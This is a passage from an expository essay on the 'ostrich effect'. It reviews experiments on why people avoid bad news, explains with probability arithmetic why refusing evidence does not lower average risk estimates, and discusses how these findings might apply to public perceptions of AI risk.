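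If people log back in to enjoy a gain, they should do so more often after a large gain than after a small one, but repeat logins became less likely as gains grew. Repeat logins also became less likely as losses grew, and people were still more likely to log back in after a gain than after an equally large loss.

Three online experiments tested the idea more directly. In one, investors named their most valuable shareholding, then received an email telling them how it had performed over the past six months and offering them money to complete a survey about it. People whose shares had gained were 20.8% more likely to complete the survey than people whose shares had lost value, though everyone had just read the result. In another, doubling the payment affected completion rates less than whether the shares had gained or lost. In the last, telling investors that the survey would include new information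 about their shares made little difference.

People gave up money to avoid answering questions about a loss they already knew of, so a wish for information can't be the main explanation. But the researchers did not decide whose shares would rise. People with winning shares may have been more interested in investing, or thought they had more worth saying about it.

These findings suggest that people avoid looking partly because of what looking makes them think about, not only because of what they might learn, as Golman and colleagues' theory implies.

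### Did looking away do any harm?

Sicherman and colleagues found that ostriches were less inclined than other investors to trade after the market fell. Among clear ostriches with a clear trading pattern, 88 traded more after falls and 117 traded more after rises. Among investors who clearly looked at their accounts more after falls, 42 traded more after falls and 5 after rises.

Trading less in a downturn may have helped these investors. Earlier research found that small investors tend to sell after prices drop and buy back too late to benefit from the recovery. A person who doesn't look can't panic and sell, but also can't buy while shares are cheap or sell before a long decline gets worse. Sicherman and colleagues knew when people traded but not what they bought or sold, so they could not tell which of these effects mattered more. The typical person in their sample traded on one day in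 two years, so looking away probably changed little for most of them.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the effect can spread from one share to others. When a recently bought share had risen, people were about 10% more likely to trade their other shares that day. This difference almost disappeared once the researchers took logins into account. People who avoided their accounts because of one disappointing share were also neglecting the rest of their investments. That could lose them money, but small investors often trade too much, so some may have been better off.

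The harm of not checking is clearer with bank accounts. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite research on users of a financial app in Iceland, who could have avoided substantial penalty payments by checking their accounts more often. An overdrawn customer can often help matters right away by moving money or putting off a purchase, while the best response to a bad week in a retirement account may be to do nothing.

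### What people believed about their money

Login records show when people looked at their accounts, but not what they thought was in them. If two investors stay away after the market falls by 5%, their login records would be identical even if one knows almost exactly how much they have lost and the other believes their own investments escaped the fall.

The investors in *Attention Utility* logged in less when their shares fell, so they must have had a fairly good idea of how the shares had done before they looked. But logins alone can't show whether people who look away are too hopeful. To test that, researchers would need investors' own estimates of what their accounts are worth, just as Oster and colleagues had people's own estimates of their risk of Huntington's disease.

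## How control, distraction and other people change the wish to know

Genetic tests and brokerage accounts give people news about their own situation that they can usually act on. With a shared danger, such as climate change or a catastrophe caused by AI, one person can do little, other people's choices affect how bad it gets, and most people can easily think about something else. Records from clinics and investment companies don't show how much these differences matter, but researchers have varied them in several experiments.

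### Something else to think about

In *Attention and Dread*, Falk and Zimmermann (2024) threatened people with electric shocks and let them choose when to find out whether they would get them. An earlier version, *Beliefs and Utility* (2016), describes the procedure. Each participant picked five envelopes from a set of ten, half of which held a red card and half a blue one. If at least three of the chosen cards were red, the participant would receive 30 painful shocks over four minutes, starting 15 minutes later. The chance of this was 50%. Participants could see their cards right away or after 12 minutes, and knowing would not help them avoid the shocks or prepare for them. People in a separate group wanted €8.30 on average to take the shocks, so the prospect was unpleasant but not terrifying.

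Of 92 participants who had nothing to do but sit in front of the shock machine, 76% chose to find out right away by looking at the cards. This counts against the optimal expectations model, in which people have no reason to want news they can't use.

Falk and Zimmermann then gave two groups of 30 people a paid general knowledge quiz and stopped it after four minutes so that they could choose whether to know right away. One group went back to the quiz for the next 12 minutes, at a computer from which they couldn't see the shock machine. The other group sat in front of the machine with nothing to do. In the idle group, 80% wanted to know right away, compared with about 48% of those who could return to the quiz.

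Falk and Zimmermann tested whether the quiz takers had only wanted to concentrate on the questions by replacing the shocks with a lottery for €2. This time, 69% of the people who could return to the quiz wanted to know the result right away, compared with 62% of those who could not. So the quiz made people less eager for news only when they had something to dread.

The groups were small, and the true effect of the quiz could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percentage points. But the result fits Golman and colleagues' theory of attention, in which bad news takes away people's peace of mind only if they have some to lose. Someone looking at a shock machine has none, so protecting it is no reason to avoid finding out.

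Two other results matter for dangers outside the laboratory. Falk and Zimmermann gave some people a less than 1% chance of a shock and others a more than 99% chance, and found no clear difference in how many wanted early news. They also let 93 people choose between seeing all five cards at once and seeing one every three minutes, and about 90% chose to see them all at once. The longer wait can't fully explain this, because more people turned down seeing the cards one by one than turned down a plain delay. People seem to have disliked the prospect of their hopes rising and falling.

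Falk and Zimmermann suggest that people can also put an event out of their minds when it is far in the future, and that this may be why so few people take the test for Huntington's disease. They did not test this, since all their participants knew that any shocks would come within minutes.

### Something to be done about it

People may also avoid bad news because they think they can't do anything about it. *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action* (Balietti, Budjan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with information about air pollution. An earlier version, *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control* (2023), gives the model and results in detail.

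In the model, a person has some belief about how many years of life pollution will cost them, which may be too hopeful. Learning the truth could spoil that hope, but would also let them choose the right amount of protection. They avoid the truth if the loss they believe in is smaller than

(E[Z] − kE[Z²]) / (1 − kE[Z]), where k = γ²/2C

Z is the true loss and E stands for an average. C is the burden of protecting oneself fully, and γ is perceived control, the share of the harm that the person thinks full protection would prevent. Suppose C is 6.25 and Z is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years, so E[Z] is 6 and E[Z²] is 52.

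| Perceived control (γ) | People avoid the truth if they believe the loss is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years |

People who expect to lose more than 6 years always want to know, because the truth is likely to be a relief. Giving people more control should therefore persuade some optimists to find out, but make no difference to pessimists.

Balietti and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 2,031 people in India, most of them young, urban and well educated. Everyone read about the dangers of air pollution, and one group also read and summarized a list of ways to protect themselves, such as wearing masks, using air purifiers and ventilating rooms properly. The researchers then asked everyone whether they wanted to see how much pollution shortened the average life in their home district. The loss was about six years on average, and almost 12 in the worst district.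 The computer followed each person's choice only 60% of the time, so some people who had declined to see the figure saw it anyway.

Participants then counted coins in pictures for two minutes. Finally, those who had seen the figure could earn money by recalling it to within half a year. Balietti and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 2,264 people in the United States, where the air is cleaner.

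| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| India: preferred not to see the figure | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| India: saw it but could not recall it | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| United States: preferred not to see the figure | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| United States: saw it but could not recall it | 16.7% | 15.3% |

The list had no effect on how many people wanted to see the figure in either country. In India so few people refused that the list could hardly have raised the number, but in the United States one in six refused, so there was room for an effect. The list clearly improved recall in India, but not in the United States as a whole.

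The effects were larger among optimists, the 18% of Indian participants who rated their local air as very good. Their air was about as polluted as that of people who gave middling ratings. The list made them about 6 percentage points more likely to want the figure and 14 points more likely to recall it. Without the list, only 45% of them could recall it. This fits the model, but the evidence on wanting the figure is fragile because Balietti and colleagues compared five groups with different beliefs. With that many comparisons, a difference this clear would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

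Optimists in the United States also recalled the figure better after seeing the list, and the published paper describes this as confirming the pattern. But the American recall test was easy to pass without remembering anything. Pollution shortened the average life by about half a year nationally and by a year and a half in the worst county. An answer of "half a year" was within the permitted margin wherever the loss was a year or less.

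It is also unclear whether people in India forgot the figure because it was upsetting. If they had, their mistakes should have been comforting, but people who had not seen the list gave answers that were slightly too high on average, and optimists tended to err further upward than pessimists. Those who read and summarized the list may have remembered better just because they spent longer on the subject than the others, who got nothing to read in its place. But people who had asked not to see the figure and saw it anyway were about 20 percentage points less likely to recall it. They may have pushed it out of their minds, or never have been interested in it.

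*The Comfort of Not Knowing*, a University of Zurich summary of the study, presents the results as evidence that people face upsetting facts more readily if they think they can do something about them. This claim goes further than the results for the whole sample, in which practical advice helped people remember bad news but did not make them more willing to hear it.

### When children begin to avoid

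Young children seem to want to know everything, and in 2025 Radhika Santhanagopalan, Jane Risen and Katherine Kinzler published experiments on when this changes. For example, according to UChicago News' *Origins of the ‘Ostrich Effect’*, they offered children a video about why a certain candy was bad for their teeth. Children aged 5 and 6 generally wanted to see it. Those aged 7 to 10 were happy to learn why their least favorite candy was bad for their teeth, but less keen to hear about their favorite.

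The younger children could already tell which information would upset them. Risen explains in Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026) that the researchers presented the choices to some of them as a "happiness game". Even 5- and 6-year-olds began to turn down unpleasant information when the goal was to be happy, but they wanted all of it when the goal was to be curious. Risen concludes that older children have begun to ask themselves, without prompting, how information will make them feel.

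The older children also used ignorance to excuse selfishness. They could take a bucket with more stickers for themselves without checking how many it left for another child, and they were more likely to avoid checking as age increased. The youngest children checked, and often still took the bucket that gave them more.

However, Risen reports that in two studies, children became keener to find out if they had done badly on a test as they got older, even though they grew less willing to hear that others didn't like them. She suspects that schools have taught them that they can improve their abilities with effort. If so, a sense of control does make people more willing to hear bad news, at least when that sense comes from years of encouragement and not from a single list. But Risen calls this speculation, and a test score also helps children know what to study.

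### When other people look away

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, concluded that one person's refusal to face bad news spreads to others when that refusal makes the bad outcome worse for them. His analysis covers both people who see warnings and explain them away and people who choose not to look.

Suppose a bank's investments are equally likely to be sound or worthless. If the investments are sound, an employee ends up with 100 points. If they are worthless, the employee does 9 points better by knowing, because they can prepare. But the employee's losses also depend on their colleagues, who will keep buying the investments unless they find out too. As in the earlier illness example, the employee's comfort while waiting is the square root of the number of points they expect to end up with.

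| | Colleagues find out | Colleagues look away |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if investments are worthless and the employee knows | 64 | 9 |
| Payoff if investments are worthless and the employee doesn't know | 55 | 0 |
| Comfort if the employee finds out | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 |
| Comfort if the employee doesn't | √77.5 = 8.8 | √50 = 7.1 |

The employee makes the same choice as their colleagues, whether that is to find out or to look away. Knowing is worth the same 9 points in both cases, but when the colleagues look away, the bad news is so much worse that the employee would rather not hear it. If everyone at the bank is like this, either everybody or nobody may end up informed, depending on what they expect of each other. This can happen even if nobody copies the others, fears disapproval or thinks that their colleagues know better.

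When one person's denial helps other people, it makes them less likely to deny the problem themselves. For example, ordinary lending to safe companies still makes money for a bank in a mild recession, so employees who ignore a gloomy forecast and keep working make the recession less harmful. Their colleagues can then face the forecast more easily.

Bénabou expects denial to spread most where people's fates are closely tied together and they can't easily leave. He mentions global warming and new, complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small risk of disaster. His evidence came mainly from case studies of failed organizations. At the energy company Enron, for instance, employees had on average 58% of their pension savings in Enron shares, and most never sold, although they could have at almost any time before the company collapsed. But they may have believed what their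 managers told them, so the case doesn't show that they were avoiding bad news.

In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) put 465 people at the University of Nottingham into 17 groups and told them that each group might have to listen to several minutes of unpleasant human screams through headphones. Each person could find out right away whether this would happen or wait until the end of the session. Finding out right away was free, and each person who chose to do so lowered the volume of any screams by about 2 points on a 100-point scale for the whole group, themselves included.

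Even so, 29% chose to wait. They rated the strength of their preference at 6.6 out of 10 on average, so they weren't just indifferent.

Before people chose, Sonderegger and colleagues told some groups that 20% of an earlier group had avoided finding out, and told others that 80% had. They also said how loud the screams would be if the new group behaved the same way, about 60 in the first case and 90 in the second. Hearing the higher figures raised the share of avoiders that people expected in their own group from 37% to 59%. The share who avoided finding out rose from 24% to 33%.

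If the 465 people count as separate cases, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. But people in each session heard only one of the two messages, so any other differences between the 17 sessions make the result less certain.

People might also have simply wanted to fit in. To check, Sonderegger and colleagues asked them how happy they would be after good news, bad news and no news. Those who expected many others to avoid the information thought they would feel worse after bad news than other participants did, but no different after good news. A wish to fit in would have made finding out less comfortable whatever the news was, so this result supports Bénabou's explanation.

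People varied widely around the average. Sonderegger and colleagues also asked each participant what they would do if none of the others avoided finding out, if 20% did, and so on up to 100%.

| What the person would do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always find out | 42.4% |
| Find out only if enough others do | 20.6% |
| Find out only if enough others don't | 19.4% |
| Never find out | 8.8% |
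| Switch back and forth | 8.8% |

About 40% of people responded to what others did, but half of them did the opposite. Sonderegger and colleagues suggest that these people care mainly about whether their prospects are good or bad overall. When most others avoid the information, the outlook is already grim, so bad news would make it only slightly worse, while good news would be a great relief. Some may also have wanted to make up for others' avoidance, since more altruistic people were less likely to avoid finding out.

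In the main experiment, avoidance rose from 24% to 43% among people who find out only if enough others do, though these figures are rough because only 96 people were in this category. Avoidance barely changed among people who find out only if few enough others do. Sonderegger and colleagues think the message did not shift this second category's expectations enough to change their choice.

They then simulated groups of people who follow the others, plus some who never find out. With one such avoider in every ten people, 22% of the group typically ended up avoiding the information. With two in ten, the whole group typically ended up ignorant. A few stubborn avoiders could therefore strongly influence a group of followers. But in the real sample 42% of people always wanted to know, so no group like it could become completely ignorant.

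### Worry and climate news

Climate change is a remote danger that everyone shares, so studies of it are a useful check on experiments with shocks and screams. *Who Avoids Climate News?* (Ejaz, Vu and Fletcher, 2025) compared people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Younger people and those on the political right were consistently more likely to avoid climate news, and a low opinion of the news was a key reason. Emotions played only a limited part. Ejaz wrote that worry did not push people away, and that fear, anger and stress were mostly irrelevant except in India and Japan. He added that a little anxiety about the climate might even keep people interested.

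This supports the view that people often avoid news because they distrust or dislike the source. But avoiding news can also reduce worry. If some people stopped following climate news because it frightened them and now feel calmer, a survey would record them as unworried and miss the fear that made them stop. Many people who skip climate news also know the main facts already, so they may be avoiding reminders rather than new information.

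### Which of these conditions AI risk meets

None of these studies asked people about AI, so applying their results to it is inference.

AI risk is easy to put out of mind because it has no date and most people have nothing like the shock machine in front of them. The quiz experiment suggests that being able to put a threat out of mind makes people less eager for bad news about it, but only if they already dread that news. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd is more like the people waiting to hear about a €2 lottery, and probably ignores the subject for another reason. News about AI also arrives bit by bit and rarely settles the question, which is how people least liked to receive news about the shocks.

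Most people have little control over AI as well. The pollution experiments give little support to the idea that this makes them avoid information, because telling people how to protect themselves did not make more of them want the facts. Having little control also makes information less useful, so someone who ignores AI risk because they can't affect it may be doing so to save time, not out of fear.

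It is harder to judge whether ignorance about AI is contagious. Everyone shares the outcome, and if public ignorance leads to weaker safeguards, each person's ignorance makes that outcome slightly worse for everyone else, as Bénabou's argument requires. But AI differs from the scream experiment in two ways.

Each participant in that study could lower the volume noticeably by finding out, whereas one member of the public who learns about AI risk has almost no effect on it. In the model, a person who dislikes bad news looks only if knowing is useful to them, and otherwise avoids it whatever other people do. Contagion is therefore more plausible among people whose decisions affect the outcome, such as the staff of an AI company or the officials who regulate it.

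The other difference is that ignorance made the screams louder, whereas other people's ignorance could make human extinction only more likely, not worse. Sonderegger and colleagues did not vary how likely the screams were. When Falk and Zimmermann varied the chance of a shock from almost zero to almost certain, people's wish to know hardly changed.

Climate change is probably the most like AI risk of these cases, and people's opinion of climate news predicted whether they avoided it better than their level of worry did. If the same is true of AI, many people who ignore warnings about it doubt the people giving them, and making the warnings less frightening would not persuade them.

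## Whether refusing evidence makes a risk estimate too low

If some people avoid evidence about a danger because it frightens them, their estimates of the danger won't necessarily be too low, because they miss any good news as well as the bad. People who follow the rules of probability can't expect evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average, so refusing it doesn't change the average estimate.

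### Why refusing does not lower the average

The example of the marked card in the first section shows why. Ten of the 52 cards have marks, including two of the 12 court cards, so the 42 unmarked cards must include the other ten. A person who checks for a mark will put the chance of a court card at 2/10 (20%) if they find one and 10/42 (23.8%) if they don't. Weighting each answer by how often it comes up gives

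10/52 × 2/10 + 42/52 × 10/42 = 2/52 + 10/52 = 12/52

This is the probability the person started with. Checking sorts the court cards into two groups but doesn't change how many there are.

The general proof works in the same way. Write D for the danger being real and k for what the evidence turns out to be. The posterior is P(D and k) / P(k), so the average posterior is

Σₖ P(k) × P(D and k) / P(k) = Σₖ P(D and k) = P(D)

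which is the prior.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, and can read a report that has an 80% chance of being alarming if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 200, and 160 of those reports would be alarming. Of the other 800 reports, 160 would also be alarming. The person should therefore put the probability at 160/320 = 50% after an alarming report and 40/680 = 5.9% after a reassuring one. Alarming reports make up 32% of the total, so the average estimate after reading is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%.

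This average covers cases where the danger is real and cases where it isn't. Suppose many people each read a separate report about the same danger. If the danger is real, most of them get an alarming report, and their estimates average 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5.9% = 41%. If it isn't real, their estimates average 15%. People who refuse to read stay at 20% either way.

For unrelated dangers, such as different people's illnesses, the refusers' estimates would be too low in some cases and too high in others, and these errors would cancel out. The errors don't cancel when everyone faces the same danger, because the refusers' estimates are then all too low if the danger is real, or all too high if it isn't, compared with those of people who read the evidence.

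So anyone who says that refusers' estimates are too low is already assuming something about how large the risk is. An observer who puts the risk at 60% expects a report to raise a reader's estimate from 20% to about 31%, while an observer who puts it at 5% expects the same report to lower that estimate to about 16%. Both are reasoning correctly, and the refusal gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

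The typical reader may also end up with a lower estimate than the refusers. In the example, 68% of readers finish at 5.9%, although the average across all readers is still 20%. A survey that compared medians could therefore find lower estimates among readers than among refusers, even if nobody in either group was biased.

All this assumes that readers know how likely each kind of report was, which is harder to judge when someone has chosen the arguments to persuade them.

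Eliaz and Spiegler's objection to models of anticipation rests on the same result. If people's comfort were proportional to their chance of being healthy, a test wouldn't change their average comfort, because it doesn't change their average estimate. Many models therefore explain avoidance by making bad news hurt more than good news helps, which implies that people will avoid the test whatever they expect. Golman and colleagues point out that Karlsson and colleagues escape this problem by assuming that beliefs affect people less when they haven't looked, while Brunnermeier and Parker, and Oster and colleagues, let people depart from the rules of probability. Estimates are too low on average only if people depart from those rules. The ostrich effect can occur even when they don't, so it isn't evidence that people who avoid information are too optimistic.

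### Stopping after bad news

People who show the ostrich effect still look at some evidence, but they look less after a hint of bad news. In the example, suppose there are two independent reports, and people read the second only if the first is reassuring.

| Final estimate | Share of people if they stop after an alarming first report | Share of people if everyone reads both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 16% |
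| 50% | 32% | 0% |
| 20% | 16% | 32% |
| 1.5% | 52% | 52% |
| **Average estimate** | **20%** | **20%** |

Nobody who stops in this way ends up above 50%, whereas 16% of people would have said 80% if everyone had read both reports. But the average estimate is the same, because half of those who stopped at 50% would have gone up to 80% and the other half would have gone back down to 20%. Any stopping rule that depends only on what people have read so far gives the same average, because at every step they can expect the next report to leave their estimate unchanged on average.

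Selective stopping can therefore explain why few people are very worried, but not why the average is low. If the danger is real, however, the people who stop early average 43%, instead of the 58% they would have averaged after reading both reports.

People who stop once they feel reassured produce the opposite pattern. Nobody falls below 5.9%, and 16% of people reach 80%.

This argument holds only if people fully account for the hint that made them stop. Suppose each report's headline accurately states its conclusion. A person who sees an alarming headline and skips the report has already learned what it concludes, and should raise their estimate to 50%. If people instead ignore alarming headlines and stay at 20% because they "haven't read" the reports, but accept reassuring reports in full, their average estimate falls to 0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 10%.

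### What does lower the average

Biased reading, selective forgetting and misreading silence can also lower the average. The table applies each of them to the example with one report.

| What the person does | Average estimate | If the danger is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and updates correctly | 20% | 41% | 15% |
| Refuses the report | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Skips reports with alarming headlines and ignores the headlines | 10% | 17% | 9% |
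| Gives alarming reports half their proper weight | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Forgets half of the alarming reports | 15% | 29% | 12% |
| Refuses the report and takes silence as reassurance | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A person's estimate may also have been too low before they refused any evidence, in which case refusing preserves the error but didn't cause it. Suppose what everyone already knows about the danger warrants an estimate of 20%, but someone puts it at 5%. If they refuse the report, their estimate stays at 5%. Reading it would raise their estimate to only about 6% on average, or to 14% if the danger is real.

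It is hard to tell whether people in general start out too hopeful. People with clear symptoms of Huntington's disease were too hopeful about their own risk. But in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020), Americans guessed the answers to factual questions, such as how many children with a form of leukemia survive five years, and 54.6% of their first guesses were too pessimistic.

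A majority can hold a comforting belief without being biased. In one survey, 88% of American drivers thought they were safer than the median driver. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) explains how most drivers could reasonably think so. Suppose 50 drivers in 100 are safe, only unsafe drivers have accidents, and 30 have had one. Those 30 know they are unsafe. Of the other 70, 50 are safe, so each can estimate a 71% chance of being safe. Then 70% of drivers think they are probably safe, yet the average estimate across all 100 is 0.7 × 71% = 50%, which is correct. To find bias, a researcher has to compare the average estimate with the true rate, or watch how people change their minds.

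### Good news and bad news about oneself

Asymmetric updating means moving one's belief further after good news than after equally strong bad news. In the table, the person who gives alarming reports half their proper weight treats them as twice as likely if the danger is real, when they are four times as likely. Their estimate rises from 20% to only 33% after an alarming report, not 50%, but still falls to 5.9% after a reassuring one. Reading lowers their estimate to 15% on average, whereas refusing to read would have kept it at 20%. If the danger is real, though, even this biased reader ends up with a higher estimate, on average, than someone who refuses.

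In the experiment on IQ and attractiveness described in the first section, Eil and Rao (2011, *The Good News-Bad News Effect*) also looked at how hints changed people's beliefs. People who got good hints changed their beliefs roughly as the rules of probability require. Those who got bad hints responded much less predictably and took too little account of how strong the hints were. In a neutral version with nothing personal at stake, it made no difference whether a hint was good or bad.

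Mobius and colleagues gave 656 students an IQ test and asked how likely they thought it was that they had scored in the top half. To reward honest answers, they asked what chance of winning a prize would be as attractive to the students as winning the same prize only if they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four hints about which half they were in and gave a new estimate after each one. Each hint was right 75% of the time.

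A student who starts at 50% should go up to 75% after one good hint. The students moved only about 35% as far as that, which would take this student to about 59%. They also moved 15% further after good hints than after bad ones. Students who received two good hints and two bad ones finished more confident than they began, even though the hints cancelled out.

Limited ability to calculate doesn't seem to explain the asymmetry, because students who did well on the IQ test were just as biased as those who did badly. Other students followed the rules of probability much more closely when they estimated a robot's performance. About 10% of the students were also willing to pay to avoid learning for certain which half they were in, and the less confident ones were more likely to do so.

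The students' main error was to respond too little to hints of either kind. Someone who makes this error and starts with a low estimate of a danger will keep a fairly low one even after reading alarming evidence, and may look as if they have avoided that evidence.

Other experiments have not consistently found asymmetric updating. Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, lists studies of how people respond to news about themselves:

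| Result | Economics | Psychology and neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| People respond more to good news | 2 | 14 |
| No difference | 3 | 1 |
| People respond more to bad news | 2 | 0 |
| No difference at first, more hopeful later | 1 | 0 |

The two economics studies in the top row are by Eil and Rao and by Mobius and colleagues. The psychologists mostly asked people how likely they were to experience an event, such as getting a certain disease, told them how common it was among similar people, and asked again. People changed their answers more when the news was better than they had expected.

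But *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics have attributed these results to ordinary Bayesian updating. Equally strong evidence for and against a risk can move an unbiased person's estimate by different amounts. In the example with the reports, someone who starts at 20% goes up 30 points after an alarming report and down 14 after a reassuring one. Someone who starts at 80% goes up 14 points or down 30. A researcher who counted only percentage points would wrongly conclude that the first person was biased toward pessimism and the second toward optimism.

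Drobner offers another reason for the disagreement. People in the psychology studies knew that the experiment would not reveal whether they would get the disease. Those in the economics studies may have expected to learn their true score, and a flattering belief is hard to enjoy when it will soon be corrected. To test this, Drobner gave people an IQ quiz and asked how they thought they ranked in a group of four. Drobner then told some that they would learn their true rank by the end of the session, and others that they would not. Both groups received hints, but only those who would not learn their rank gave more weight to good hints than to bad ones. In this group, people who had received good hints also rated the quiz as more important for success in studies and work. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*. According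 to its catalog summary, they reproduced all the findings and found no coding errors.

Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, found that people updated more on good news than on bad even when they would learn their true rank four weeks later. So people may favor good news even if they will eventually learn the truth, as long as they won't learn it soon.

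People who estimate the risk from AI are in a similar position to Drobner's hopeful group, since they will not learn the answer soon and may never learn it. But his participants were judging their own intelligence, whereas news about AI is not evidence of how clever or attractive the reader is. A related experiment, *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization*, found that people updated more optimistically when researchers made an IQ test seem more informative about them.

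### Good news and bad news about the world

Thaler tested whether people favor good news when it isn't about them. Participants answered each question with a guess they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants could earn money by judging which. Since they considered both directions equally likely, neither message should have affected how much they trusted the source. On the question about leukemia, where a higher answer was good news, anyone who trusted "higher" more than "lower" was favoring good news.

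Across 5,692 judgments, 1,521 people on average gave good news a 57.5% chance of being true and bad news a 57.8% chance. The same method did detect bias on other subjects. People rated news that suited their political party as 5.3 percentage points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than they thought as 8.5 points more likely. Any general preference for good news must be less than about a third the size of these effects.

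In a follow-up survey, 69% of people expected good news of this kind to make others happier. In a separate survey of different people, only 36% thought it would bias others' reasoning toward the good news, and about as many (30%) thought it would do the opposite. So the good news probably mattered to people, but it didn't distort their judgment.

This result is a problem for the idea that people discount warnings about AI just because they are unpleasant. However, a low survival rate for leukemia threatens other people's children, whereas an AI catastrophe would also threaten the reader. The political result may be more relevant. If people come to associate concern about AI with one political side, some will distrust alarming news about it and others will distrust reassuring news, so the average risk estimate could rise or fall.

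Experiments with money have also given mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues mention one that found no asymmetry in how people judged their chance of winning a prize. But Golman and colleagues describe a study by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar in which people could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. People offered more to play when they learned that the minimum number of red balls was higher than they had first been told, but they didn't offer less when they learned that the maximum was lower.

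### Seeing what one hopes to see

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found little wishful thinking because most offered people something to win. They ran five experiments with 1,714 people, most of whom stood to lose something. In the first, participants wore a device that could give a mild but painful electric shock. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that one direction, say left, meant a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the chance of a shock, and they earned more money by answering accurately.

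If people see what they hope to see, they should make more mistakes when the patch tilts in the dangerous direction. This happened in every experiment with a threat:

| Participants | Threat | What they had to judge | Loss of accuracy when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | The tilt of one patch | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Losing money | The tilt of one patch | 16.5 points |
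| 426 | Losing money | The overall tilt of eight patches | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Losing money | Whether more dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |
| 300 | Losing money | The tilt of one patch | About 14 points |

In the last experiment, another 300 people did the same task but started with nothing and won 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the people in the table started with £16 and lost 50 pence. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8. Those who could win money showed the opposite bias and were about 5 points less accurate when the pattern was good for them. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some were hedging by saying they hadn't seen the winning pattern, which gave them a chance of the accuracy bonus if they didn't win.

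The shock experiment also tested whether the average belief matched the prior. The dangerous pattern appeared half the time, so people's estimates of the probability that they had seen it should have averaged 50%. They averaged 48.57%, a small but statistically clear difference.

Wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was hard to make out. In the shock experiment, it reduced accuracy by about 8 points for the hardest patches and by only about 2.5 for the others. Paying people more for correct answers made little difference, even when the bonus rose from 5 pence to £10, except in the experiment with the dots, where people had time to count them. There, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, and those who always counted showed hardly any.

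This goes against Brunnermeier and Parker's prediction that people distort their beliefs less when mistakes harm them more. Money helped only when it led people to get better evidence. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect on their accuracy. If the same is true of AI risk, the ambiguous evidence may make people prone to wishful thinking, and the enormous stakes may add little to that tendency.

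People differed in how prone they were to wishful thinking, and these differences were fairly stable. Their scores in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their scores in the other half. Most people showed at least some wishful thinking, but some were too gloomy, which a group's average can hide.

Engelmann and colleagues also review studies that found little or no wishful thinking. One found it in only one of three tasks. Another team tried to repeat an unpublished experiment that had found wishful thinking, but found pessimism instead. Krizan and Windschitl analyzed earlier studies together and found that people's hopes affected which outcome they predicted but not the probabilities they stated, and an AI risk estimate is a stated probability.

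Even the largest effect in these experiments is small compared with the differences between people's AI risk estimates. A 16.5-point loss of accuracy means that people report the threatening pattern about 8 points too rarely, or 42% of the time when they should report it 50% of the time. This changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. A person who says 0.1% when the evidence warrants 10% is wrong about the odds by a factor of more than 100. Small distortions could build up to an error that large over many pieces of evidence, but it would take about 15 of this size, all in the same direction.

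### Forgetting

People can also read bad news, update correctly and then forget it. Suppose that half of those who read an alarming report forget it and go back to 20%. The average estimate is then 0.16 × 50% + 0.16 × 20% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 15%. If people forgot reassuring reports just as often, the average would stay at 20%, so forgetting lowers the average only when people forget bad news more often than good news.

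Drobner cites an experiment by Zimmermann in which people at first gave equal weight to good and bad feedback about their performance, but later became too optimistic as they found ways to suppress the bad feedback. *Motivated Procrastination* (2024) reports a similar pattern among people who had four weeks to complete an unpleasant task of unknown length. Because of biased memory, those who had more room to fool themselves became too optimistic about how much work the task would take and put off more of it.

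An experiment that tests people's beliefs minutes after they hear the news would miss this effect. But forgetting doesn't always make people's beliefs more comforting. In the Indian pollution experiment described in the last section, people who had forgotten how many years of life they were likely to lose tended to guess slightly too high.

### Taking silence as reassurance

A person who has never looked into a danger may think, "If it were serious, I would have heard about it." This can be good reasoning. If a clinic promises to phone only when a test is positive, a week without a call is good news, but only if the patient has kept their phone on.

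In the example, a person who refuses the report will hear nothing whether it is alarming or reassuring, so their estimate should stay at 20%. If they assume that an alarming report would have reached them anyway, they will treat the silence as a reassuring report and lower their estimate to 5.9%. This mistake lowers the average more than anything else in the table, and it affects only people who haven't looked at the report.

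The right answer depends on how much news gets through. Suppose that half of all alarming reports do reach people who avoid them, through friends or headlines. The chance of hearing nothing is then 60% if the danger is real and 90% if it isn't, and someone who has heard nothing should put the danger at

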